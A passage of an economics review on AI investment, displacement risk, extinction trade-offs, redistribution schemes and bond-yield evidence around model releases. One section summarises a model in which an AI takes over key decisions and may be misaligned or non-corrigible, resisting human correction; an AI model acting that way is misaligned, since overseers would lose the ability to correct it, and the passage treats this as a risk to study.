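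If a boom has a 4% chance of happening each year, there is a 44% chance of no boom in 20 years. In Wachter and Wachter's simulations, the average gain in GDP by 2050 is 30% if the moderate scenario happens first and 231% if the singularity does. In the second case, gains range from 58% to 440% across the middle 80% of simulations, so at the low end AI adds nothing after 2030.

For a firm deciding what to build, though, the long-run probability is one of the least important numbers in the model. It raises the optimal capital stock by only 5.7%. AI's current capabilities and the chance of a boom in the next year or two matter far more.

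### Why booms raise the required return

So far r has been fixed at 15%, as if global investors would supply any amount of money at that rate. Wachter and Wachter also calculate returns for the case where one representative household owns everything and shares in the booms. The results below are for γ = 3 and a 4% annual probability.

| AI's share of the economy | Risk-free rate | Equity premium |
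|---|---|---|
| No AI booms | 3.63% | 0.39% |
| 8% (moderate) | 3.81% | 0.42% |
| 19% (transformative) | 4.00% | 0.55% |
| 39% (singularity) | 4.18% | 1.00% |
| 100% (limiting case) | 4.16% | 3.53% |

In the limiting case, the AI sector has become the whole economy, and a boom immediately raises everyone's consumption by 93%. The often-quoted rise of 3 percentage points in the equity premium comes from this case. If AI stayed at 39% of the economy, the premium would rise by only 0.6 points.

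The premium rises because booms make shareholders richer just when stocks pay most. Displacement reverses this. For example, suppose a share will be worth $2 if an event with a 4% chance happens and $1 otherwise. Suppose also that consumption does not change in other years, investors are perfectly patient, and γ is 3.

| | Event doubles the investor's consumption | Event cuts the investor's consumption by a quarter |
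|---|---|---|
| Weight on a dollar after the event | 0.125 | 2.37 |
| Price of the share today | $0.97 | $1.15 |
| Expected return on the share | 7.2% | −9.5% |
| Return on a safe bond | 3.6% | −5.2% |
| Premium on the share | 3.6 points | −4.3 points |

The share is the same in both columns, but its owner wants compensation for holding it in the first and will pay extra for it in the second.

The calculation also weakens the 4% estimate. In the limiting case, booms add 3.7 percentage points to both expected growth and the return investors require, so the ratio of prices to consumption does not change. If real investors behaved this way, share prices would contain no information about p. The estimate works only if the required return does not rise much when booms become more likely.

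### Whose money the firm is investing

The same difference should affect how much firms build. The next table replaces the fixed return with the value that shareholders place on a dollar after a boom, and keeps the 15% discount for years without a boom. This adds Chen's idea of displacement to Wachter and Wachter's condition.

| Shareholders after a boom | Weight on a dollar | Change in capital, p = 1% | Change in capital, p = 4% |
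|---|---|---|---|
| 93% richer (γ = 3) | 0.14 | −3% | −13% |
| Value every dollar equally (Wachter and Wachter's firm) | 1 | +1% | +6% |
| A quarter poorer (γ = 4) | 3.2 | +15% | +72% |

If a firm's owners expect to share in an AI boom, the prospect of one should lead the firm to build slightly less capacity, because they would be rich in the boom anyway and would prefer to have the money now. A firm whose owners fear displacement should build much more, since its profits would insure them against it. Most large technology companies have both kinds of shareholder, along with founders who may expect to do very well, so it is unclear how much weight these companies should give to profits in a boom.

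If fear of displacement has pushed up the price of AI shares, it has also made capital cheaper for AI companies, and they will build more for that reason alone. This makes it harder to infer the size of the productivity jump from their spending. A fall in the required return from 15% to 10% would cut the implied jump from 2.7 to 2.2. Wachter and Wachter think the required return probably rose over the period, which would make the jump larger.

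### A bubble

Spending reflects managers' beliefs, which can be wrong. If firms build 2.69 times as much capital and no boom has happened, the last dollar invested earns 21 cents a year, which is less than the 25 cents lost to depreciation and leaves no return for investors. Wachter and Wachter say the build-out would then be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

They call their estimate conservative because it assumes that firms expect only to break even on the last dollar they invest. In slides on the paper, they also call it an upper bound on the true gain. These descriptions are compatible because the estimate is the smallest gain that managers must expect, and the true gain may be smaller still if managers are too optimistic.

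One precedent is the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more cable than customers then needed. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter replies that all the cables are now in use and that investing too little is also a mistake. She says the largest US companies have generally invested well over the past 20 years. Her interviewer disagrees, citing Meta's spending on the metaverse.

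The paper makes a similar argument about railways. The US network grew from 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. Companies abandoned about 63% of it, but only decades later, when cars and motorways had replaced trains.

These precedents are less reassuring for AI, because track and cable remain usable even if customers arrive years late. A server that depreciates at 25% a year has less than a quarter of its value left after five years. If demand arrives five years late, the buildings and power connections will still be useful, but the chips will have lost most of their value.

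Demand has been strong so far. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the companies' third-quarter results, gives annual revenue growth of 39% for Amazon's cloud business, 48% for Microsoft's Azure and 103% for Google Cloud. Their combined revenue was about $440 billion a year. Even in the moderate scenario, the AI sector eventually has to produce about $2 trillion a year. The three would reach that in about four and a half years if they kept growing at 40% a year, the rate Amazon's chief executive expects for its cloud business in 2027 and 2028. The comparison is rough because Wachter and Wachter's AI sector is broader than cloud computing, but the required growth does not look absurd.

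Some of this demand depends on the same optimism as the investment in AI capacity. Wachter and Wachter base part of their 2027 figure for Amazon on commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic to use its chips. If those companies' forecasts are too optimistic, Amazon's spending will be too high, so that spending is not independent evidence that the forecasts are right.

### A race to build

Firms might also overbuild because each hopes to win the whole market. Wachter and Wachter cite Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, who showed in 1980 that winner-take-all research races can lead to too much total investment. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied jumps range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so they conclude that managers must expect a large productivity gain even then.

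This doesn't fully answer the objection. A company with 20% of the market that expects to reach 54% would also want 2.7 times as much capital, even if AI didn't improve. Five such companies could all plan for this, although at most one could be right. The separate calculations count an expected gain in market share as a gain in productivity.

A race does not always lead to overbuilding, however. Suppose five equal companies each have a one-in-five chance of winning the whole market, however much they build. In the model, each should then build 55% less than if it were certain to keep a fifth of the market, because its capital is worthless if it loses. Companies overbuild only if they overestimate their chances of winning or can improve them by building more. Building more may well improve a company's chances in AI, where more computing power helps companies train better models.

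Market power works in the other direction, because a monopolist holds back supply to keep prices high. It would build less for a given productivity gain, so observed spending would imply a bigger gain. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that she sees companies "viciously competing", which fits her model's assumption of competition. Asked whether companies might be counting on a government bailout, she said that the model leaves this out and that a bailout would be a mistake. Companies that expected one could rationally invest with less confidence in AI.

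### Financing and wages

Wachter and Wachter assume that firms can always raise the money they need at the same cost. Large technology companies are now close to testing that assumption. In the year to September 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had a combined $62 billion left after capital expenditure, down from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. In the third quarter, all except Microsoft spent more than their operations brought in. 王 reports that the rating agency S&P expects the largest AI builders as a group to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

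A firm can sensibly borrow to build something that will pay for itself over several years. But lenders will want a higher return as its debts grow, and they may stop lending just when a disappointing year has left it short of cash. A firm that could lose access to credit should build less than the amount the formula gives, even if its average forecast is correct.

Physical bottlenecks also affect investment. Wachter and Wachter point out that spending has accelerated each year. If one boom had happened before 2024 and ordinary costs of expansion were the only obstacle, spending should have been highest at first and then slowed. They suggest manufacturing times and power supply may explain the acceleration, and Microsoft recently cut its 2026 plans by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Managers may also have become more optimistic each year, in which case the surge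 reflects several changes in belief rather than a single boom.

The assumption about wages matters more for the forecasts than for the estimated jump they are based on. In the model, output outside the AI sector stays on its normal path, so workers replaced by AI must find equally productive work elsewhere. Jessica Wachter said of the AI companies in the model that "they grab the profits and we all just pay them money". If displacement cut consumer spending, those companies would earn less than the model predicts. The model also ignores any benefit to other industries from cheaper AI, and Wachter agreed that this makes its GDP figures too low.

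### The value of waiting

A firm that is unsure whether a boom is coming can build now or wait. Waiting has no value in Wachter and Wachter's basic model, because firms can sell unwanted capital for what it cost. In that version, if no further boom arrives by 2030, AI companies sell off more than $460 billion of capital in a single year. In reality, they would all be trying to sell at once, with few buyers.

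Suppose instead that firms cannot sell their capital and can only let it wear out. A firm sees a 50% chance of a boom next year and a 4% chance in every later year. The table shows how much more capital it should build than if booms were impossible, using the model's other values.

| Type of capital | Firm can resell at full cost | Firm cannot resell |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, losing 25% a year | +78% | +68% |
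| Buildings, losing 5% a year | +78% | +44% |

Being unable to resell servers makes little difference, because if the boom does not come, the firm can stop replacing them and its excess capacity will be gone in about two years. Excess buildings would last around six years, so the firm should be much more careful about investing in them.

This suggests building long-lived capacity cautiously and buying chips freely, but a data centre and its power supply take longer to build than chips take to install. A firm that waits for proof of a boom may have nowhere to put the chips. It can reduce this risk by securing land and grid connections early, or by renting space, though long leases are also hard to escape. Fitzgerald reports that Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. If Alphabet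 cannot cancel or resell these commitments, they limit its flexibility much as buildings do.

The option to wait also affects what we can infer about a firm's beliefs from its spending. Firms that cannot resell capacity should build less for any given belief about AI, so if they are building this much, they must be more optimistic than the basic model implies. But waiting is worth less in a race, since a rival may take the customers first, so a firm that builds quickly could be very confident about AI or only afraid of being late.

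## Deciding whether society should block AI, insure against it or redistribute its gains

Households and firms must take the chance of a singularity as given. A government can lower that chance by slowing or stopping AI development, and can also change who gains if a singularity happens. Of the three options, only blocking AI prevents extinction, but insurance or redistribution could be enough if the main danger is displacement.

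### Trading growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers a society that can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises everyone's consumption by g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that people have survived is e^(−δT). Nobody is displaced, because everyone consumes the same amount.

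One more year of AI gives people extra consumption worth g × u′(c) × c, and costs them δ × u(c) because they might die. Society should therefore stop when

u(c) / [u′(c) × c] = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the US today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the right side is 10. With those values, society should run the AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

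How soon that happens depends on risk aversion. Jones adds a constant to the usual utility function so that being alive is better than being dead, which has a utility of zero:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

With today's consumption set to 1 and γ = 2, ū has to be 7, and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, which takes four and a half years. The table adds a row, calculated from the same formulas, for γ = 4, which Chen uses.

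| γ | Years of AI | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.18 | 1.6% |

If δ is 2% instead of 1%, the right side of the condition is 5. Life is already worth more than that, so society should never start, whatever its risk aversion. Jones says both values of δ are made up, and nobody knows the true risk well enough to choose between them.

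### Unlimited consumption

In Jones's second model, society faces the risk once, when it adopts the AI, instead of every year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. The last row again applies his formulas to γ = 4.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |
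| 4 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 26% |

At γ = 1 or below, utility has no upper limit, so people should accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this unappealing. When γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū. At γ = 2, ū is 7 and life today has a utility of 6, so even unlimited consumption would add only a sixth. That gain would justify a one-in-seven risk of death if consumption would otherwise never grow. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide half the gain, which lowers the maximum acceptable risk to one in fourteen.

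Longer lives change the answer far more than wealth does, because extra years do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. At γ = 4, a household that lost half its consumption to job displacement would still be better off by Jones's measure if AI also halved its death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, so the event would no longer be in the household's left tail. However, the household would have to afford the treatments, and it might have lost its health insurance along with its job.

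Society could also delay AI, which Jones notes may be sensible if safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. In his second model, with growth of 10% and γ = 2, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the extinction risk from 1% to about 0.8%. At γ = 1, the delay would have to cut it to about 0.3%. A cautious society, with a higher γ, should therefore accept a delay for quite a small improvement in safety.

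### When the acceptable risk is below 1%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter conclusion. In their model, growth rises from 1.75% to around 30% a year only if AI takes over the most important decisions, because human decision-making would otherwise hold the economy back. People can then die out in two ways. The AI may be misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human survival from the start. Or its goals may look fine at first and turn out to be harmful later, when the AI resists any correction, which makes it "non-corrigible". The total risk is

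p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

where p₁ is the chance that such an AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that it is misaligned and p₄ that it is non-corrigible. Setting all four to 50% gives 19%.

The next table shows when developing the AI is worthwhile in their main case, with γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% a year. The last column repeats the calculation with Jones's value of life.

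| Danger | Growiec and Prettner's limit | With a year of life worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction at a later date | No sooner than 196 years | No sooner than 63 years |
| Immediate extinction | 0.28% chance | 16% chance |
| Extinction after 50 years | 1.2% chance | 68% chance |

The difference comes from where each model sets utility to zero. Growiec and Prettner set it to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. If people consumed 16 times the subsistence level, it would be worth six years of consumption. So the 0.28% limit, which they attribute to realistic risk aversion, depends mostly on a very high value of life. Higher risk aversion would also lower the limit, to about 1.7% at γ = 4 with Jones's value of life.

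They also consider a yearly extinction risk that grows with the economy, rising with the logarithm of consumption. In this case, their planner with γ = 1.5 would essentially never develop the AI.

### Spending on safety

If nobody can stop AI, society can still pay to make it safer. Growiec and Prettner calculate what share of their consumption people would permanently give up to remove the risk. At γ = 1, people would give up 87.5% to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This result is much less sensitive to the value of life, and using Jones's figure for that value lowers it only to 80%. For comparison, they cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

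No amount of spending is certain to remove the risk, however. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, allows for this. If s is the fraction of income that society spends on safety, the best s satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests at least 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk. The remaining life of an average American is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three figures implies that society should spend 1.8% of its income on safety.

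The full model assumes a 1% risk, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending a year's entire GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large. In most of the cases Jones tries, spending at least 1% of GDP is justified even if people care nothing about future generations. The exceptions combine a low risk with spending that barely reduces it, and we know very little about how effective such spending would be.

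Safety spending that prevents extinction makes insurance against displacement more useful, because people are more likely to survive a singularity but can still be displaced by it.

### A household that blocks AI because it cannot insure

In Chen's extension of the hedging model, a household can veto AI development even though total output would rise. The extension adds a good version of the singularity to the bad one, and output rises by 50% in both. In the bad version, which is Chen's main case, the household consumes 25% less. In the good version, its share of consumption rises from 70% to 100%, so it consumes 2.14 times as much. Blocking AI permanently reduces consumption by a fraction κ (kappa).

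Let q be the chance that a singularity is the good version. If blocking costs nothing and extinction is impossible, the household should block when

q × 2.14^(1−γ) + (1 − q) × 0.75^(1−γ) > 1

Chen sets q, the probability of the good version, at 70%. At γ = 10, the left side is 4.0, almost all of it from the bad version, and the household prefers to block AI, even when blocking costs 1% of consumption, as in Chen's example. If the household could trade private AI shares, it would consume 50% more in both versions and let development go ahead.

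The example depends on very high risk aversion. At γ = 4, Chen's value in the rest of the paper, the left side is only 0.78, so the household would not block AI even if blocking were free. It would block AI for free only once γ reaches about 5.1, and would pay 1% of its consumption to do so only once γ reaches about 9. Even at γ = 10, it would pay no more than about 1.2%.

A less optimistic household might block AI at ordinary levels of risk aversion. At γ = 4, it would block if doing so were free and it thought the good version had less than a 60% chance. It would give up 1% of its consumption to block if it thought the chance was below 45%. Chen's good version is also very generous to the household, since it leaves the AI owners with nothing. If the household kept only its 70% share in the good version, it would choose free blocking at a γ of about 4.6 instead of 5.1.

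### Why the treatment of extinction matters

Chen's example includes a 5% chance that a singularity kills everyone, which causes the error Chen admits in the preface. Under the proposition, a sufficiently risk-averse household blocks AI if it cannot insure, and an insured household does not block it if blocking has a small cost. Both parts hold if the model leaves out extinction.

Insurance can replace a household's lost income, but it doesn't help if the household dies. An insured household may therefore still want to block AI, depending on how the model values death. The table shows the choice at γ = 10, with Chen's other numbers.

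| Treatment of extinction | Household without insurance | Household with insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | Blocks | Allows |
| Utility of zero, while all living has negative utility (Chen) | Blocks | Allows |
| Consumption of zero in the usual formula, so utility is minus infinity | Blocks | Blocks |
| Jones's value of life | Blocks | Blocks |

Chen describes a utility of zero as conservative. This is true for the uninsured household, which blocks AI even though the assumption makes AI more attractive. The opposite is true for the insured household, because the assumption removes its main reason to block AI.

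With Jones's value of life, Chen's argument also holds to some extent at ordinary risk aversion. At γ = 4, with blocking costing 1% of consumption, an insured household should accept AI if no more than about 1.0% of singularities end in extinction, and an uninsured household if no more than about 0.6% do. Lack of insurance therefore makes households less willing to accept AI, but if the extinction share is above about 1.0%, both should block it.

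### Redistributing the gains afterwards

Chen then asks whether a government could help by taxing the AI owners after a singularity and giving the money to the household. Some of the revenue is lost to waste, fraud and administration, and the fraction lost rises with the tax rate. If τ (tau) is the tax rate and d measures how wasteful the system is, the household receives

τ × (1 − d × τ) × AI owners' consumption

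With a tax of 30% and d at 0.9, 27% of the revenue is lost. In the large singularity, the economy's output rises from 100 units to 1,000. The household's consumption falls from 70 units to 35, and the owners have the other 965. Taxing the owners raises 289.5 units, of which about 211 reach the household. The household ends up with about 246 units, which is 3.5 times its starting level, instead of the half it would have without the transfer.

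The table compares this with the main case, where output rises by half. Only the 3.5-fold result is in Chen's paper, and the rest follows from the same formula.

| | Output up 50% | Output up tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Household before the event | 70 | 70 |
| Household afterwards, no tax | 52.5 | 35 |
| Household afterwards, 30% tax | 74 | 246 |
| AI owners afterwards, 30% tax | 68 | 676 |
| Lowest tax that restores the household to 70 | 23% | 4% |
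| Revenue that could be lost at a 30% tax before the household falls below 70 | 40% | 88% |

Chen calls the transfer system in this example grossly inefficient, but a loss of 27% is not extreme. In the large case, the result would hold even if the system wasted far more. A transfer also works in the main case, though with much less room for error.

### Whether a government could collect the tax

Chen assumes that the government can tax everything the AI owners consume, but owners could move abroad, hide their income or use their wealth to influence the law. With a 30% tax, the government would need to reach about 82% of their consumption to protect the household in the main case, a moderate singularity, but only 17% in a large one. Redistribution is therefore less reliable in a moderate singularity, which most economists would probably consider more plausible.

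The government might also have lost much of its other revenue. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood point out that rich countries rely mainly on taxing wages, so AI could shrink their tax base just when people most need support. Taxing consumption could replace some of this revenue at first, but they argue it may become inadequate if autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and use more and more of the resources.

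A similar problem arises if human owners reinvest most of their gains. Suppose they reinvest 80% and the government taxes only the part they consume. In the main case, a 30% tax would raise the household's consumption from 52.5 to just 57, still 19% below its starting level. In the large case, consumption would end up at 77, slightly above the starting level.

Taxing the reinvested part would raise more money now but leave less capital to tax later. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to catch from a growing stock. The best tax rate on AI systems depends on how much people discount the future. But displaced households would find it hard to wait, which is a strong argument for taxing some of the gains early.

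In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood also warn against taxing every use of AI alike. They distinguish final services, which people consume, from productive investment. A monthly subscription to an AI companion would be a final service, while an AI that designs factory equipment would be productive investment. Taxing productive investment could slow the growth that is supposed to fund the transfers.

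### Whether people would believe the promise

A transfer after the event helps the household even if nobody expected it. But to stop the household from blocking AI, the government has to convince the household beforehand that the transfer will come.

Suppose the government in Chen's veto example, without extinction, promises the 30% tax from the table. If blocking AI costs 1% of consumption, the household lets AI go ahead once it thinks the promise has at least a 15% chance of being kept. If blocking is free, it needs to be about 79% sure. The 15% threshold is so low only because the household was close to accepting AI even without the promise.

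AI owners have a good reason to make this promise. In the main case, their consumption more than doubles even after the tax, from 30 to 68 units, while a successful veto would leave them at 30. They have much less reason to keep the promise once the singularity has happened, because the household can no longer threaten a veto and the owners have more money to spend on lobbying. A tax that takes effect automatically would be harder to escape than a promise to legislate later, although a future government could still repeal it.

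The tax could also discourage companies from building AI capacity, an effect that is not included in Chen's model. In Wachter and Wachter's investment condition, a 30% tax on the returns from capital after a boom reduces the amount a firm builds by about 3% if the boom has a 4% chance of happening next year, and by 28% if the chance is 50%. A contingent tax therefore reduces investment only slightly while a boom is unlikely. Announcing it early also gives firms time to plan, whereas a sudden tax in the middle of a boom might make them fear more taxes.

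### Owning a share in advance

A government that already owned part of the AI companies would not have to tax their owners later. Assuming no waste, to restore the household to its starting level, the public would need about 18% of the AI owners' consumption in Chen's main case and 3.6% in the large case.

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites the economist Giacomo Corneo's argument that a public investment fund can share the returns on capital without the economic damage that very high income taxes cause. The paper's example is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's mineral wealth. Oil revenue is easier to share than AI profits because a company cannot move an oilfield to another state.

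How the fund gets its shares determines whether it insures people or redistributes to them. If the government buys listed AI stocks at the market price with money from ordinary taxpayers, those taxpayers are paying for their own insurance. This helps people who have no savings or never buy shares, but it doesn't make households as a group richer. A fund of listed stocks also leaves out the private companies that receive most of the gains in Chen's model. If companies have to hand over shares without payment, wealth moves from their owners to the public straight away, whether or not a singularity happens.

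Future companies are again the hardest part, but a government, unlike a household, could require every new company above a certain size to issue some shares to the public. Founders would then receive less for their work, and some would start their companies elsewhere.

### Windfall commitments

AI companies could also commit by contract, in advance, to give away part of any extremely large profits, as *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes. In the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe defines these as profits above 1% of gross world product, a threshold that is now more than $1 trillion a year.

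A worldwide version of Chen's singularity would probably meet this condition. AI owners consume 65% of all output in the main case, so more than 60 equally large companies would have to share the gains before each company's share fell below 1% of output. If all the money went to displaced households, the companies would need to give up about 18% of the owners' total, or 3.6% in the large case. But the clause directs the money to causes that benefit everyone. If the companies shared it equally among the world's people, a displaced office worker in the US would get no more than anyone else.

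A clause might also make AI development safer. Suppose two companies are racing for a prize of 100, and one can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60% by neglecting safety. The higher chance is worth 10 to the company if the winner keeps everything, but only 5 if the winner has to give half away. The danger to its owners' lives is the same either way, so a company that has signed the clause has less reason to take the risk.

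Companies expect to give up little by signing while such profits seem unlikely, so they are most likely to agree early. Getting all of them to sign is difficult. A company that signs alone may find it harder to raise money than rivals that promised nothing, and if one of those rivals earns the profits instead, displaced households receive nothing from the clause. A law could bind every company within a country, but like a tax, it would depend on future governments.

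## Testing the models against bond yields and stock returns

Researchers can test these models against bond yields because different kinds of singularity push yields in different directions. Real yields, which are returns after inflation, are the most useful. In the United States, investors read them from Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices.

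The table shows what happens in Chen's model when the annual probability of an event rises from zero to 0.1%, with γ at 4. Every event except extinction raises output by half. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| Event that becomes more likely | Change in real yields | AI stocks relative to other listed stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Boom, household consumption up 50% | Up 9 basis points | Up 0.4% |
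| Extinction | Up 11 basis points | No change |
| Displacement, household consumption down 25% | Down 24 basis points | Up 7% |
| Displacement, household consumption down 50% | Down 167 basis points | Up 42% |

Real yields should rise if good news about AI makes a shared boom or extinction more likely, and fall if it makes displacement more likely. In the displacement case, AI stocks should also outperform other stocks. Share prices alone are harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could rise or fall.

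### Growth and interest rates in past data

The claim that an AI boom would raise yields depends on a link between expected growth and real interest rates, which earlier studies had trouble finding. Chow and colleagues studied inflation-linked bonds from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, and found that higher real yields tended to be followed by faster economic growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. They got similar results for a larger group of countries, where they estimated real rates on ordinary bonds using surveys of inflation forecasts from 89 countries. They also examined changes in growth forecasts and surprises about patents to get closer to cause and effect.

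According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version of the paper finds that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and actual growth across countries. Many earlier studies used shorter-term rates, where causation can run the other way because high interest rates slow the economy for a few years.

The 20-year comparison is weaker than it looks because the US yields begin in 1999 and the growth data end in 2022. At most four starting years have a full 20 years of growth after them, and those periods overlap almost entirely. The survey evidence is broader, but the historical data include no boom that made bond buyers poorer. The data therefore support the prediction for a shared boom but don't test the prediction for displacement.

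The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) is the idea that prices reflect the available information. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that because real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Displacement adds a third possibility, which is that the probability of a singularity has no effect on yields. In Chen's model, this happens if 27% of singularities would cut bond buyers' consumption by a quarter and the rest would raise it by half, because the two effects on yields cancel out. If the bad ones halved consumption, they would need to be only 5% of the total. We can therefore infer little about timing from low yields unless we already know who would gain. In the abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution, Maresca also advises caution about inferring beliefs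 about AI from long-term yields.

Yields are no longer low. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported in August that US 30-year real yields were near an 18-year high at around 3%. The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). With the parameter values Chow and colleagues use, a 3% rate corresponds to growth of about 2% a year, so yields are still far below what a confident forecast of explosive growth would imply.

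The reasons for the rise are disputed. Analysts told Robertson that heavy borrowing was a leading cause. Technology companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, and the US government's deficit was about 6% of GDP. A Reuters columnist puts more weight on productivity, arguing that a long-term surge is lifting estimates of normal interest rates even as workers' share of GDP declines. The level of yields reflects all of these forces, so how yields move when news about AI arrives is more informative.

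### Yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by an average of more than ten basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release.

Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so the periods around them overlap. To separate their effects, Andrews and Farboodi estimate

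Δy(t) = Σ α(j) + ε(t)

Here Δy(t) is the change in a bond's yield on day t, and ε(t) is the effect of everything else. The sum covers every release within 15 or 30 trading days of day t, depending on the window used, and α(j) is the average effect j trading days after a release, or before it if j is negative. If one lab released a model five trading days ago and another will release one in three, today's change helps to estimate both α(5) and α(−3). Adding up α across the window gives the total effect of a release.

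Thirty events is a small sample, and yields move for many other reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test to estimate how often such falls happen by chance. They replaced the real dates with random ones from the same calendar year 5,000 times and counted how often the random dates produced a change as extreme as the real one. This assumes that release dates are effectively random within a year, which would be wrong if one lab's release makes the others hurry.

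Andrews and Farboodi's time-shift test avoids that assumption. It keeps the release dates fixed and slides the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. But the test needs 199 days of data after the last release, so they had to drop every release after 7 July 2025.

They also divided the releases using Metaculus, the forecasting site. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of the other 13. The table gives p-values, the probability of a change at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect. The p-values account for the number of different bonds in each test.

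| Releases | Permutation, 15 days each side | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 where forecasters expected AI sooner | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 where forecasters expected AI later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is strongest for the 17 releases in the shorter window. Longer windows let in more unrelated news, which makes the results noisier.

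A clear result in one group and none in the other does not prove that the groups differ. A better test is whether yields fell more when forecasts moved more. They did in the 15-day window, where the rank correlation between the two changes was 0.61 for 10-year TIPS and the p-value for all the bonds together was 0.003. The correlation was much weaker in the 30-day window and not statistically significant.

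Oddly, yields did not rise after the disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases may not have been bad news overall. In another Metaculus question, forecasters estimate the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040. That probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 releases, but it also rose by 0.5 points around the other 13. Nearly all of that difference comes from releases in 2022 and 2023, because forecasters were already almost certain after that.

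The timing is also puzzling. Yields usually started falling 10 to 15 trading days before a release, and two to three weeks is a long time for news of an unreleased model to be moving the Treasury market. Some outsiders get early access, but METR, for example, received GPT-4.5 only seven days before the public did.

The falls around the 17 releases do not depend on any one event, such as the release of GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. At long maturities, they also remain statistically significant after Andrews and Farboodi control for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. The results at long maturities were still unusual when the researchers drew the random dates only from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

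### A separate test with shorter windows

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, looked only at the three days around each release, which leaves less room for other news. They studied the natural rate of interest, r\*, the short-term real rate that should prevail once temporary disturbances have passed. They estimated it from bond prices with four models, each of which removes the extra return that investors demand for holding long-term bonds.

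The four estimates rose by 96 to 147 basis points from their lows in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025. But they fell by a combined 23 to 35 basis points in the three-day windows around 26 AI release dates. Most of the rise came between 2021 and 2023, and the first AI date in the study is the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. AI is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise.

In Christensen and Rudebusch's figures, real yields for the period five to ten years ahead fell by about 63 basis points in the same windows. The decline in r* accounts for 37% to 56% of that fall, depending on the model. The rest comes from changes in what investors charge for risk or for holding bonds that are harder to trade.

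A reason for caution is that the estimates also fell by 6 to 39 basis points around Federal Reserve meetings, even though they were rising overall. Falls around selected dates were therefore not unique to AI in these years.

### What the gap between two kinds of bond can rule out

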